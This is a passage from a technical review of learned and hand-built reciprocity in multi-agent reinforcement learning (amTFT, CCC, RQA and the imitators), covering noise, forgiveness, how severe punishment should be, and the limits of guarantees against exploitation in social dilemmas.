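| Wang and colleagues' detector | Before play, to record examples | In training only | No, screen images only | Cooperative and defecting | No | 2 |
| Imitator with a niceness network | No | No | Yes, and its states | None | Yes | 2 or 5 |
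| Reciprocator | No | Yes | Yes | None | No | 2 |
| Reciprocal Q-Augmentation (RQA) | No | No | Yes | Optional | Same actions and same ranking of outcomes | 2 |

Whether a method is hand-built or learned does not determine what it requires. The Reciprocator learns everything during play but needs to see its partner's rewards, while CCC is hand-built and uses no information about its partner once play begins. The imitator and RQA avoid needing the partner's rewards by treating the partner's payoffs as similar to the agent's own, so they require some kind of symmetry.

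### Why the imitators fell short of amTFT in Coins

Eccles and colleagues attribute amTFT's lead over their imitators in Coins to the strong signal it gives a learning partner that defects. The signal is strong because an amTFT agent switches between two very different ways of playing.

A thief loses 0.2 points per theft on average if the other player steals back after 60% of thefts, and 1 point if it always steals back. Because the number of games needed to detect an effect grows with the inverse square of its size, the thief would need about 25 times as many games to notice the weaker response, given the same random variation in scores. Eccles and colleagues suggest making the imitator's response more extreme by having it match the highest and lowest points of its partner's recent niceness, instead of the fading total it matches now.

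The evidence for this gap is indirect. Eccles and colleagues compared their results with a published graph instead of running amTFT. They gave no numerical comparison because they had rebuilt the game. In the original, a new coin can appear only when the board has none. In theirs, every empty square has a 0.5% chance of producing a coin at each step, so several coins can be on the board at once.

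The partners differed too. The amTFT score of 63 points comes from two amTFT agents playing each other, whereas the imitators played a selfish learner. In another experiment, closer to the imitators' situation, Lerer and Peysakhovich fixed one player's strategy in Coins and trained a selfish beginner against it. The beginner learned to grab every coin when the fixed player always cooperated or always defected, but learned to cooperate when the fixed player used amTFT.

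This supports the view that a sharp response teaches well. But the amTFT agent had finished training before the beginner started, whereas an imitator has to learn the game and how to reciprocate while its partner is also learning. The experiment also covered only Coins, because training in the Pong game was unstable.

### Three conditions that defeat amTFT

Eccles and colleagues name three features of a game that make amTFT hard to use but do not stop their own agents from learning to reciprocate.

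If the designer has no accurate model of the game, or simulating it takes too long, the agent must judge its partner with a learned function. Lerer and Peysakhovich got a learned Q-function to work in Coins by adding a second stage of training, in which one player mixed cooperative, defecting and random play while its partner kept cooperating. They added it because cooperators never steal, so games between cooperators gave the network no examples of theft. The resulting function maintained cooperation, though less efficiently than rollouts. The imitators have a similar difficulty, since their niceness network gets few examples of any action the innovator rarely takes.

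**Cleanup has no unique cooperative policy.** The group earns the most when some agents clean the river and others eat apples, but the total reward does not determine who does which. If an amTFT agent learned to expect its partner to clean, and the partner learned to collect apples while the other player cleaned, the agent would count the partner's apples as gains from defection and punish it, even though the partner was cooperating.

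**Degrees of cooperation.** Eccles and colleagues argue that an agent switching between fixed policies can't easily match a partly cooperative partner. Of the three objections, this is the weakest against hand-built methods in general, because some of them do give graded responses. Wang and colleagues' hand-built agent mixes its two policies in any proportion, and amTFT adjusts the length of its punishment to the size of the partner's gain. Both do this by following the designer's rule, without learning during play.

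Eccles and colleagues ended by proposing a hybrid, in which the agent learns what to reciprocate but responds by switching between distinct policies.

### Reciprocal Q-Augmentation

RQA, Morri and colleagues' method from October 2026, is close to that hybrid. The agent learns both of its policies, but the designer sets the rule for switching between them by hand.

The agent's model of its partner consists of three parts:

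- An encoder reads the state and both players' moves, step by step, and keeps a memory of them.
- An inference function turns that memory into a short list of numbers that describes how the partner is currently playing.
- A conjecture function takes this list, the state and a move that the agent is considering, and gives the probability of each reply.

Training favours models that give a high probability to the partner's actual moves. It also penalises abrupt changes in the list of numbers, so one odd move should not look like a new strategy.

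The agent then scores its possible moves as follows:

cooperative score = Q(own move, partner's move) + α × Q(partner's predicted move, own move)

defecting score = Q(own move, partner's move) − α × Q(partner's predicted move, own move)

The second Q-value takes the moves in reverse order, which puts the agent in its partner's place. The weight α can differ between the two scores.

In a single round of Morri and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0. Defecting always earns the agent 1 point more than cooperating, and cooperating always gives the partner 3 points more. If the agent expects its partner's move to be the same either way, the cooperative score favours cooperation when α is above one third. If it expects the partner to copy its move, cooperating gives the partner only 2 points more, and α has to be above one half. With a large enough α, the agent cooperates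 even with a constant defector, which explains why a selfish PPO learner could exploit the agent when it lacked the switch.

The published formula needs care in a larger game because it swaps the players' moves but leaves the state unchanged. This makes little difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In CleanUp-Lite, however, the players stand in different places, so the formula estimates what the agent would gain by making the partner's move from the agent's own position. If the agent is among the apples and its partner is at the river, that estimate is a poor guide to what the partner would gain. Eccles and colleagues handled a similar problem in Coins by swapping the colours in the innovator's view.

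Morri and colleagues say that the agent does not need access to its partner's policy, but their training formula averages over the partner's actual probabilities for each move. A designer without that access would have to use the model's predictions instead.

### The switch

The running total that triggers RQA's punishments, here called G, is a standard statistical tool for detecting when a process has changed:

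new G = max(0, old G + expected value − actual value)

The expected value assumes that the partner follows the agent's own cooperative policy, and the actual value uses the partner's real move. When G passes a threshold, the agent defects for K steps.

Suppose the agent's cooperative policy still defects one time in ten because its training method encourages some randomness. The expected value of cooperating in a single round is then 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Each defection by the partner adds 2.7 to G, and each cooperative move by the partner subtracts 0.3. With a threshold of 5, two defections in a row trigger a punishment, but nine cooperative moves cancel a single defection. The agent therefore tolerates about as much defection as its own cooperative policy produces. If that policy always cooperated, the partner's cooperative moves would subtract nothing, and two defections would trigger a punishment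 however far apart they were.

### Results of RQA

Morri and colleagues first tested the cooperative policy alone, against a copy of itself. It reached the highest combined reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and the Traveler's Dilemma, which QMIX, a method that trains agents on their total reward, did not reach in any of the three. In CleanUp-Lite, RQA also had the highest combined reward of the methods tested and divided it evenly, while QMIX left one agent with much more than the other. These results show that an agent can learn to cooperate without seeing its partner's rewards, but the tests did not involve reciprocity because the switch was off.

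The tests of reciprocity paired RQA with a PPO learner. Morri and colleagues chose PPO because it had produced the lowest combined reward in self-play, which made it the hardest partner to steer towards cooperation. The switch brought the pair's joint payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma to 5.99 out of a possible 6, and by the end of training RQA was using its cooperative policy almost all the time.

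In CleanUp-Lite, the pair earned slightly less with the switch than with unconditional cooperation (16 points against 18), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Still, punishment could plausibly reduce the pair's earnings here. The switching agent landed about 12,000 zaps during training, twice as many as the unconditional cooperator, and a zapped partner cannot clean the river for five rounds, which leaves fewer apples for both players.

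Morri and colleagues blame the game's need for coordination and suggest that future agents could learn when to switch and for how long. Their result also bears on Eccles and colleagues' second condition. In CleanUp-Lite, as in Cleanup, players can divide the work in more than one way, and learning both policies did not remove that difficulty.

### Comparisons that change one part

No published experiment in this line of work has matched a full amTFT agent against imitators, Reciprocators or RQA in the same game. Some have compared two versions of one agent that differ in how much the designer supplies:

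| Part of the agent | Version with more prior knowledge | Version with less | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measure of cooperation (Eccles and colleagues) | Hand-coded score | Niceness network | Nearly equal in Cleanup; hand-coded better and faster in Harvest |
| Forecast of an action's effects (Lerer and Peysakhovich) | Rollouts | Learned Q-function | Both maintained cooperation in Coins; rollouts did so more efficiently |
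| Cooperative and defecting policies (Morri and colleagues) | Trained before play | Learned during play | Equal in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt; 19.3 against 16.8 in the Traveler's Dilemma |

The version with more prior knowledge did at least as well in every comparison, as expected when that knowledge is correct. But the learned version was often only slightly worse, and the last result has margins of error of 1.7 and 2.9 points. A designer who lacks a simulator or a good hand-coded score may therefore lose little performance by letting the agent learn.

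Other studies do not compare hand-built reciprocity directly with learned reciprocity. Peysakhovich and Lerer compared CCC with amTFT, both hand-built. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* compared Reciprocators only with other learners. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with exact payoffs, where mutual cooperation gives −1, a Reciprocator averaged −1.05 to LOLA's −1.08. M-FOS did slightly better than the Reciprocator, averaging −0.98 to its −1.06.

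Stastny and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. They trained agents with amTFT and LOLA on the Prisoner's Dilemma and Coins, and with both methods the agents typically cooperated with partners from separate training runs. However, they paired agents only with others trained by the same method, and both methods had full access to the other player's rewards.

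### What a fair test would need

A fair test would put all the agents in the same games with the same rules, as Peysakhovich and Lerer did for CCC and amTFT in Pong. It should also count training before the game begins, because amTFT's self-play runs in Coins lasted 40,000 games, whereas an imitator does all its learning alongside its partner. The test should follow Lee and colleagues in reproducing each rival method from its original settings, checking it against its published results and flagging any that fail. At least one game should require players to divide the work, because RQA's switch stopped helping in that kind of game.

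The agents should then play with unfamiliar partners. Cross-play with agents from other training runs is a start, but those agents were usually built the same way. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of games for testing agents with partners they did not train with, includes a ready-made set of partners for Coins. Some always cooperate or always defect, and others adjust to the tested agent's behaviour. One of them enters a "spiteful" state in which it seeks out the tested agent's coins at its own expense, then takes coins of every colour for 75 steps. An agent tuned to amTFT's style of punishment might do badly with such a partner.

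An agent that scores well against fixed partners can still be exploited by a partner that learns its weaknesses. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, extorters learned to exploit an agent that coped well with fixed strategies. A fair test would therefore freeze each agent, or its learning rule if it keeps learning, and train exploiters against it.

Lee and colleagues tested their own learned rule against exploiters for six rounds. The exploiters could see the agent's current policy and choose their own after each of its updates. A hand-built agent should face exploiters that know just as much about it, including its threshold and the length of its punishments.

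The test should report both the exploiter's gain and the agent's loss, because the two can differ widely in a social dilemma. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a partner that always defects against a grim-trigger agent averages close to 1 point a round in a long game. Both players then earn about 2 points a round less than they would from mutual cooperation.

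## Noise, forgiveness and the severity of punishment

A grim trigger agent causes the same loss when its partner defects only once, by accident. Such accidents can happen when an agent's move comes out wrong, or when its partner misreads the move or misjudges what it was worth. Game theorists call these errors noise, and since the 1980s they have studied how much a strategy should forgive to allow for it.

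### How one mistake traps two tit-for-tat players

Suppose that each intended move has a small chance of flipping, and that both players see the flipped move. Here A means to cooperate in round 2 but defects:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | C | D (mistake) | C | D | C | D |
| B | C | C | D | C | D | C |

The alternation lasts until someone makes another mistake. If the player due to retaliate cooperates by accident, the pair returns to mutual cooperation, and if the player due to cooperate defects by accident, both start defecting. These two accidents are equally likely, and a mistake by either player during mutual cooperation or mutual defection restarts the alternation. Over a long game, the pair therefore spends a quarter of its rounds in mutual cooperation, a quarter in mutual defection and half in alternation.

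When two tit-for-tat players sometimes make mistakes, each cooperates half the time in the long run and averages 2.25 points a round, compared with 3 without mistakes. These averages are the same for any error rate above zero. Rarer mistakes only delay the decline. If one move in a hundred is flipped, the first mistake comes after about 50 rounds on average. Mahadew and Shock credit Per Molander with showing in 1985 that tit-for-tat breaks down even at arbitrarily small error rates.

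### Three repairs and their costs

**Generous tit-for-tat** cooperates after its partner cooperates, and also cooperates with probability *g* after its partner defects. The best *g* is the highest one that still makes defection unprofitable. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and with rare errors and patient players, two conditions limit it:

- A partner that defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains 5 − 3 = 2 points. In the next round, it meets a defection with probability 1 − *g*, which costs it 3 − 0 = 3 points. The defection doesn't pay if 3(1 − *g*) ≥ 2, so *g* can be at most 1/3.
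- A partner that always defects averages 5*g* + 1(1 − *g*) = 1 + 4*g*. This is no more than the 3 points from cooperating if *g* is at most 1/2.

The lower limit applies, so *g* is one third. In general, *g* is the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P). At this rate, a partner that alternates between defecting and cooperating earns the same as one that always cooperates, so a designer who wants a clear incentive to cooperate should forgive slightly less often. Patrick Grim notes that Nowak and Sigmund (1992) simulated populations with random errors and found that generous tit-for-tat, rather than tit-for-tat, eventually prevailed.

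**Contrite tit-for-tat** accepts punishment for its own mistakes. Each player keeps track of who is in good standing. A player loses good standing by defecting without provocation and regains it by cooperating. The strategy defects only when it is in good standing and its partner is not. If A defects by accident, B retaliates in the next round while A cooperates because it has lost good standing. Both cooperate afterwards.

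This works only if the players agree about what happened. If B misreads A's cooperative move as a defection, B punishes A, and A sees an unprovoked attack and punishes B. The two then take turns punishing each other, as two tit-for-tat players do.

**Win-stay, lose-shift**, or Pavlov, is the third repair. It recovers quickly from a mistake, but a constant defector can exploit it every other round.

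The percentages in the table are the share of cooperative moves when each strategy plays a long game against a copy of itself, calculated from the strategies' rules. The last column gives the average points per round that a constant defector earns against each strategy in a game without errors, where a constant cooperator would earn 3.

| Strategy | 1% of moves flip | 5% | 10% | 20% | Constant defector earns |
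| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always cooperates | 99% | 95% | 90% | 80% | 5 |
| Tit-for-tat | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (*g* = 1/3) | 97% | 88% | 79% | 67% | 2.33 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 98% | 91% | 83% | 71% | 1 |
| Pavlov | 97% | 86% | 76% | 61% | 3 |

All three repairs prevent most of the damage at low error rates. Contrite tit-for-tat has the best results and gives a defector nothing extra, but it needs the most information. Pavlov gives a partner no reason to prefer cooperation to constant defection, which is why Mahadew and Shock's agent learned to exploit it.

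Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared the same three approaches using tournaments, theory and ecological simulations, in which successful strategies become more common. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective when its partners had not adapted to noise. When its partners had adapted, contrite tit-for-tat was even better at quickly restoring cooperation without the risk of exploitation. Pavlov was not robust.

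The rules suggest why a contrite player's success depends on its partner. If a contrite player makes a mistake against an ordinary tit-for-tat player, it accepts one retaliation and the two return to cooperating. But if the tit-for-tat player makes the mistake, the contrite player retaliates, the tit-for-tat player copies that retaliation, and the cycle continues. Generosity can end the cycle whichever player made the mistake.

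### How people respond to noise

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people play the kind of noisy Prisoner's Dilemma that Rand and colleagues later used. In the main treatments, one move in eight was flipped. Players knew the error rate and learned when their own move had been flipped, but not when their partner's had. A player who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the partner gained 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the treatment.

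The paper distinguishes leniency, which is not punishing a first defection, from forgiveness, which is going back to cooperation after punishing. People showed more of both when there was noise:

| | Noisy games where cooperation can be an equilibrium | Games without noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperated right after the partner's first defection | 63–77% | 13–42% |
| Returned to cooperation after it had broken down | 18–33% | 6–28% |
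| Used strategies that look back more than one round | 65% | 28% |

Relatively few players used tit-for-tat or Pavlov. The most common cooperative strategies included tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, and versions of grim trigger that wait for two or three defections. If one move in eight is flipped at random, tit-for-tat would punish a constant cooperator after 12.5% of its moves, while tit-for-two-tats would do so after only about 1.6%. But a partner can defect every other round against tit-for-two-tats without being punished. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, that partner averages 4 points per round.

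In the treatments where cooperation could be an equilibrium, the successful strategies were lenient. But in every treatment a substantial number of people always defected, and no strategy accounted for more than 30% of players. Games averaged only about eight rounds, so the experiment couldn't distinguish long punishments from permanent ones.

When cooperation was most valuable, moderate noise did not reduce it, but heavier noise did. People cooperated in 78% of rounds without noise, 82% when noise flipped one move in sixteen, and 59% when it flipped one in eight. FORRT's entry on the study, *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, lists one replication, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, and records it as successful.

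### Forgiveness settings in learning agents

Leniency and forgiveness are separate settings in most reciprocating agents:

| Method | What it tolerates before punishing | What ends the punishment | What makes the punishment harsher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| amTFT | Estimated gains by the partner of up to T | *k* steps have passed | A larger α, which lengthens *k* |
| CCC | A shortfall in its own reward, set by the percentile *q* and the slack α | Its own reward is back above the threshold | A higher threshold, which takes longer to regain |
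| Eccles and colleagues' imitator | Nothing; any gap in niceness affects its training reward | The remembered niceness fades at rate γ | A γ closer to 1 |
| Reciprocal Q-Augmentation (RQA) | Estimated losses of its own, up to a trigger level | K steps have passed | A larger K |

Both amTFT and CCC have a parameter called α, but raising it makes amTFT harsher and CCC more lenient. Lerer and Peysakhovich write that a higher α also makes false alarms in amTFT more damaging.

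None of these agents has a rule for contrition. An amTFT agent could have one, since it already has cooperative policies for both positions and could compute the debit for its own actions. It could then accept a punishment of the right length and avoid the endless echo between two amTFT agents described earlier. This would again depend on both agents evaluating each action in the same way.

### How estimation error accumulates

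A learning agent can raise a false alarm even if noise never flips a move, because it adds up estimates that each contain some error. Both random error and the bias in a learned Q-function build up in the total, and random-walk theory gives an estimate of how fast the random error grows. The figures below are calculated this way and are not experimental results.

RQA keeps a running total that never falls below zero. Suppose that the partner always cooperates and that each step adds an error that averages zero and has a typical size (standard deviation) of *s*. The total then passes a threshold H after about (H/*s*)² steps on average. If the error instead has a constant bias *b* towards seeing defection, the total passes H after H/*b* steps:

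| Threshold H | Random error *s* | Steps to a false alarm from random error | Steps to a false alarm from a bias of 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 25 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 400 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 400 | 200 |

The first formula slightly underestimates the time because the total moves in jumps. In the first row, the true average is closer to 125 steps, so an agent with these settings would still punish an innocent partner about eight times in a 1,000-step game.

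Doubling the threshold makes random false alarms a quarter as frequent, but it only doubles the time until a bias causes one. Averaging more rollouts reduces random error, but it doesn't reduce bias from a faulty simulator or from a partner whose cooperative style differs slightly from what was expected. Bias therefore matters more as games get longer.

The total in amTFT has no floor, so errors can also push it below zero. With a threshold of 1 and an error of 0.1 at every step, about a third of games would have a false alarm within 100 steps and about two thirds within 500. In other games, the total would drift downwards, which would let the partner gain more by defecting before the agent responded. If the total reached −1, the partner could gain 2 points this way. A floor prevents this but makes false alarms more frequent.

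The amTFT agent slows this accumulation by setting the debit to exactly zero, without running rollouts, whenever the partner makes the move that the cooperative policy would have chosen. If two cooperators choose the same move 95% of the time, a 500-step game contains only about 25 uncertain debits. The chance of a false alarm is then under 5% if the error in each is 0.1, and about two thirds if it is 0.6, as in the earlier example with 50 rollouts.

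A fixed threshold that works in a short game can therefore fail in a long one. CCC avoids part of this problem because its threshold changes at every step to allow for the widening range of outcomes that chance can produce.

Other methods can be adapted in at least two ways:

- **Subtracting an allowance.** Quality-control engineers who use the kind of running total on which Morri and colleagues based their switch often subtract a small amount at every step. The formula for RQA has no such term, although randomness in the agent's cooperative policy can have a similar effect. With a threshold of 1 and an error of 0.1, an allowance of 0.02 raises the average time to a false alarm from about 125 steps to about 1,000, and an allowance of 0.05 raises it to about 140,000. But a partner can then take slightly less than the allowance at every step with little risk of punishment. At 0.02, that comes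 to almost 10 points over 500 steps.
- **Discounting old evidence.** If the total shrinks by a factor γ at every step, as the imitators' niceness does, random error stops growing. With an error of 0.1 at each step, its typical size settles at about 0.23 if γ is 0.9 and about 0.71 if γ is 0.99. A slow thief also benefits. With γ at 0.9, a partner that gains 0.05 at every step never brings the total above 0.5.

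Without a floor, a discount or an allowance, amTFT limits the partner's total unpunished gain to about T, however long the game lasts. These additions protect cooperators in long games but weaken the limit.

### Choosing the severity

The partner must expect to lose more from punishment than it gains by defecting, given that the agent may miss the defection. In the earlier example of a four-round punishment, a defection raised the chance of punishment by only 0.4, so the penalty had to be at least 2.5 times the gain. An amTFT agent that detected only 40% of defections would also need an α of at least 2.5. But a higher α increases the harm from each false alarm, and poor detection makes each punishment less likely to be deserved.

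Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest raising α after each punishment, because otherwise a constant defector can exploit an amTFT agent every time the agent resumes cooperating. In a noisy game, however, false alarms would also raise α. If α doubled each time, a cooperative partner would face a penalty 32 times larger after five false alarms, and the agent would gradually turn into grim trigger. Lowering α again after a long period of cooperation could reduce this risk, but a patient defector could exploit that.

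### Tests with noise in 2025 and 2026

Willis and colleagues tested programs written by language models in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025). They asked each model to devise aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and these strategies were then turned into code. The programs played matches of 1,000 rounds, and in some matches each move had a 10% chance of flipping.

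Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, repeated the test with four newer models and three styles of prompt. In simulated populations of 12 agents, the more successful attitudes spread until only one was left. The table shows how often that was the aggressive attitude, over 500 runs with the most direct prompt:

| Model that wrote the strategies | Equal start, no noise | Equal start, noise | Aggressive majority, no noise | Aggressive majority, noise |
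| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| Expected by chance | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

From an equal start, noise made aggressive outcomes more common for all 12 combinations of model and prompt. When aggressive agents began as the majority, noise removed most of the cooperative strategies' advantage. Zúñiga Bolívar points out that strategies like tit-for-tat depend on clean signals of cooperation, so even those from a capable model should be somewhat sensitive to noise. The experiment did not vary how forgiving the strategies were, and each model supplied only one set of strategies, so the differences between models are uncertain.

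Language models that choose their moves one at a time also introduce noise. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) measured how often models departed from the standard strategy that best matched their play in ten-round games. The rate ranged from about 7% to 21% of rounds, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano had the highest rates. Some of these departures may be deliberate moves that fit none of the standard strategies. If they were all random errors, two generous tit-for-tat players with the highest error rate would cooperate only about two thirds of the time.

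An agent that learns about its partner during play can also forgive by learning slowly. In their preliminary runs, Mahadew and Shock varied how often their agent updated its estimate of its partner's behaviour. They also tested the simpler version that ignores the possibility of errors. These are the average points per round when 10% of moves flipped and both agents planned five rounds ahead:

| Rounds between updates | Noise-aware agent against its copy | Simpler agent against its copy | Noise-aware agent against tit-for-tat |
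| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1.93 | 1.53 | 2.60 |
| 10 | 2.03 | 1.93 | 2.57 |
| 20 | 2.38 | 2.33 | 2.59 |
| 50 | 2.76 | 2.61 | 2.52 |

When the noise-aware agent played a copy of itself, it gained much more from updating slowly than from knowing about the noise. Mahadew and Shock explain that frequent updates amplify the effect of accidents on the agent's estimate. The update interval made little difference against tit-for-tat, whose rule never changes. Each figure averages only five runs of 1,000 rounds.

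All three noise tests use a game with two moves. For agents with learned policies in larger games, the closest equivalent is still Peysakhovich and Lerer's Risky Pong (2017), which randomizes rewards rather than moves. Morri and colleagues tested the newer RQA in games where both players saw the full state and moves were never flipped, so its trigger level and punishment length have been tested against little noise other than errors in the agent's own estimates.

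## How far the guarantees against exploitation reach

An agent that tolerates noise also tolerates some cheating. Lerer and Peysakhovich proved a theorem about the best way to play against amTFT, and Peysakhovich and Lerer proved one about CCC, but both theorems leave a partner some ways to profit at the agent's expense.

### The amTFT theorem

The theorem covers an idealised amTFT agent that has exact Q-functions and punishes any positive debit. Let d* be the largest debit that a single action can produce in any state, and let δ be the discount factor. Suppose that in every state, the partner's value under mutual cooperation exceeds its value under mutual defection by more than d*/δ. Then a partner that knows everything about the agent earns the most by cooperating while the agent cooperates and defecting while the agent punishes. If play starts in cooperation and nobody makes an error,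 the two cooperate for ever.

The proof uses the one-deviation principle. In a discounted game with bounded rewards, a policy is optimal if a player can never gain by changing a single action and then going back to the policy. To the partner, the amTFT agent is part of the environment, and the partner's situation consists of the state of the game and the number of punishment steps left. There are two cases:

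1. **During a punishment**, the agent defects for the remaining steps whatever the partner does. The theorem assumes that the defecting policy is the partner's best reply to this, so no other action helps.
2. **During cooperation**, one deviation gains the partner at most d*. Because of discounting, a long enough punishment costs the partner almost as much as permanent mutual defection, so some finite punishment costs more than d*/δ. The punishment starts one step after the offence, which multiplies its cost by δ. The cost is still more than d*, so the deviation doesn't pay.

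In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, d* is 2 and permanent mutual defection lowers the partner's discounted payoff by 2/(1−δ). The condition holds when δ is above 1/2, the same threshold at which grim trigger starts to deter defection. The agent needs two rounds of punishment when δ is 0.95 and five when δ is 0.51.

The proof also requires a punishment that makes the punished player lose more than d*/δ. The algorithm picks one that makes them lose more than α times the debit, so α should be at least 1/δ. If α is much larger than that, the gap between cooperation and defection has to be larger too, or no finite punishment will satisfy the algorithm's rule.

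### When the assumptions fail

Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that any two cooperative policies work together and divide the rewards the same way. Their proof does not use this assumption, because an all-knowing partner would follow the agent's own idea of cooperation. A partner trained separately doesn't know that idea, and if it cooperates differently, the agent may punish it. The pair can then lose the gains from cooperation even though neither player is trying to cheat.

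The guarantee assumes that a defecting pair stays an equilibrium for any finite time. This holds in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting is the best reply to a defector in every round, but it can fail in a game with lasting effects. Suppose the agent punishes its partner in a two-player version of Cleanup by eating apples and ignoring the river. The partner may do best to clean during the last steps of the punishment, so that apples are plentiful when cooperation resumes. It then loses less from the punishment than the agent calculated. With an α of 1.2 and a δ of 0.95, the punishment still deters if the partner recovers no more than about 12% of the calculated loss.

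Lerer and Peysakhovich think the assumption is usually close enough to the truth. Where it is not, they suggest training another agent against a partner that defects for a known number of steps and then cooperates. This gives an estimate of the best reply, which the original agent can use to calculate how long to punish.

**A large enough gap between cooperation and defection.** In Wang and colleagues' Fruit Gathering game, mutual cooperation scored 78.5, mutual defection 75.6 and a lone defector 118. If each episode counts as one round, a defector gains 39.5 points and then loses only 2.9 in each round of punishment. Punishment therefore deters defection only if the discount factor δ is above 0.93. A policy that actively harms the partner would increase the loss per round.

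The gap also closes at the end of any game with a fixed length, because little future reward is left to take away. A partner that knows when the game ends can defect in the last few steps without being punished. An amTFT agent keeps cooperating until its partner's debits lead it to stop, so cooperation doesn't unravel from the end as it does between two self-interested players.

The guarantees assume exact Q-functions and no noise. With estimated values, almost every action has a debit slightly above or below zero, so the idealised agent would punish constantly. The practical agent avoids this with a threshold T, but its partner can then gain up to T without being punished. It is in the partner's interest to stop there, because crossing the threshold brings a punishment that outweighs everything it has gained, provided that the agent calculates the punishment from the running total W. Errors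 also make the agent sometimes punish a cooperator, so false alarms interrupt cooperation that would otherwise be permanent.

### A partner that never learns

The theorem limits a partner's gain from defecting but not the agent's losses. Lerer and Peysakhovich note that in an endless game, a constant defector exploits amTFT infinitely many times, once after each punishment.

If δ is again 0.95, α is 1.2 and one defection crosses the threshold, the agent repeatedly cooperates for one round and defects for two against an opponent that always defects. The opponent earns 5, 1 and 1, an average of 2.33, which is less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. The agent earns 0, 1 and 1, an average of 0.67. Over 1,000 rounds, it earns about 333 points less than it would by always defecting, whereas tit-for-tat would lose only one point.

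Raising α after every punishment, the remedy mentioned earlier, would limit these losses. If α doubles each time, the punishments in this example grow as follows:

| Offence | α | Rounds of punishment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 1.2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2.4 | 3 |
| 3rd | 4.8 | 6 |
| 4th | 9.6 | 13 |
| 5th | 19.2 | 63 |
| 6th | 38.4 | For ever |

The last punishment is permanent because even defecting forever lowers the partner's payoff by only 40 points in present value, less than the 76.8 the rule requires. The defector therefore exploits the agent six times, however long the game lasts.

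### What CCC guarantees

Peysakhovich and Lerer's theorem concerns the long-run rule, under which the agent cooperates while its average reward is above a threshold. It makes two promises:

- **Cooperation wins.** If the partner always follows the cooperative policy, both players' average rewards approach what mutual cooperation pays.
- **Defecting doesn't pay.** If the partner's policy keeps the agent's long-run average below the threshold, the partner's own average ends up no higher than what mutual defection pays.

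The first proof assumes that mixing some defection into its play against a cooperator never lowers a player's earnings. With a cooperative partner, the agent's average is then at least the mutual cooperation rate, whatever mixture of policies it has used. Because that rate is above the threshold, the agent's total points get further and further ahead of the total needed to meet the threshold. Eventually the lead is so large that bad luck will almost certainly never erase it, and from then on the agent always cooperates.

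In the second proof, if the agent's average settles below the threshold, the agent eventually defects at every step. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, so the partner can then do no better than to defect too.

Under either promise, a partner can still profit by keeping the agent just above the threshold. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, as in the simplified lake of the Fishery example, an agent earns 3 from mutual cooperation and 0 from cooperating with a defector, so a slack α of 0.05 again puts the threshold at 2.85. A partner that defects in just under 5% of rounds leaves the agent slightly above 2.85 and goes unpunished. The partner earns 5 in those rounds and 3 in the rest, an average of about 3.1.

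| Slack α | Threshold | Most the partner can defect unpunished | Partner's average | Agent's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 2.85 | 5% of rounds | 3.1 | 2.85 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 10% | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 30% | 3.6 | 2.1 |

The best response to CCC is therefore to cheat up to the limit. With a slack of 0.05, the partner gains about 100 points over 1,000 rounds by doing this, and the agent loses about 150. The partner's gain grows with the length of the game. By contrast, an amTFT agent with exact estimates and a threshold of 3 would allow only one defection, worth 2 points, in a game of any length. A designer can reduce the slack in a long game because luck has more time to average out.

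A partner can also save up the defections it is allowed. After 1,000 rounds of mutual cooperation, it can defect 52 times in a row before the agent's average falls to 2.85. If the game ends there, the partner keeps the extra 104 points.

Peysakhovich and Lerer write that if a learning partner ends up playing its best response, a CCC agent can guarantee itself at least the mutual defection payoff in the long run. They add that CCC offers no general guarantee against adversarial partners, which try to destroy value and not just to cheat. The threat of mutual defection doesn't deter a partner that doesn't care about its own reward. The defecting policy may also be a poor defence, since it learned to play against a selfish opponent and not a hostile one. In Coins, for example, a hostile partner could give up its own coins to race for the agent's.

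### Training a partner to exploit the agent

A proof covers every partner but holds only under its assumptions. A designer can also test a fixed agent by training a new one to earn as much as possible against it and seeing whether the new agent finds a way to exploit it. Lerer and Peysakhovich ran this kind of test in Coins, in the experiment with a selfish learner described earlier. The selfish agent learned to cooperate with a fixed amTFT agent, but it learned to take every coin against a fixed player that always cooperated. It also learned to take every coin against a constant defector, though much more slowly, because a fully trained defector reaches the coins quickly and leaves a beginner few successes to learn from.

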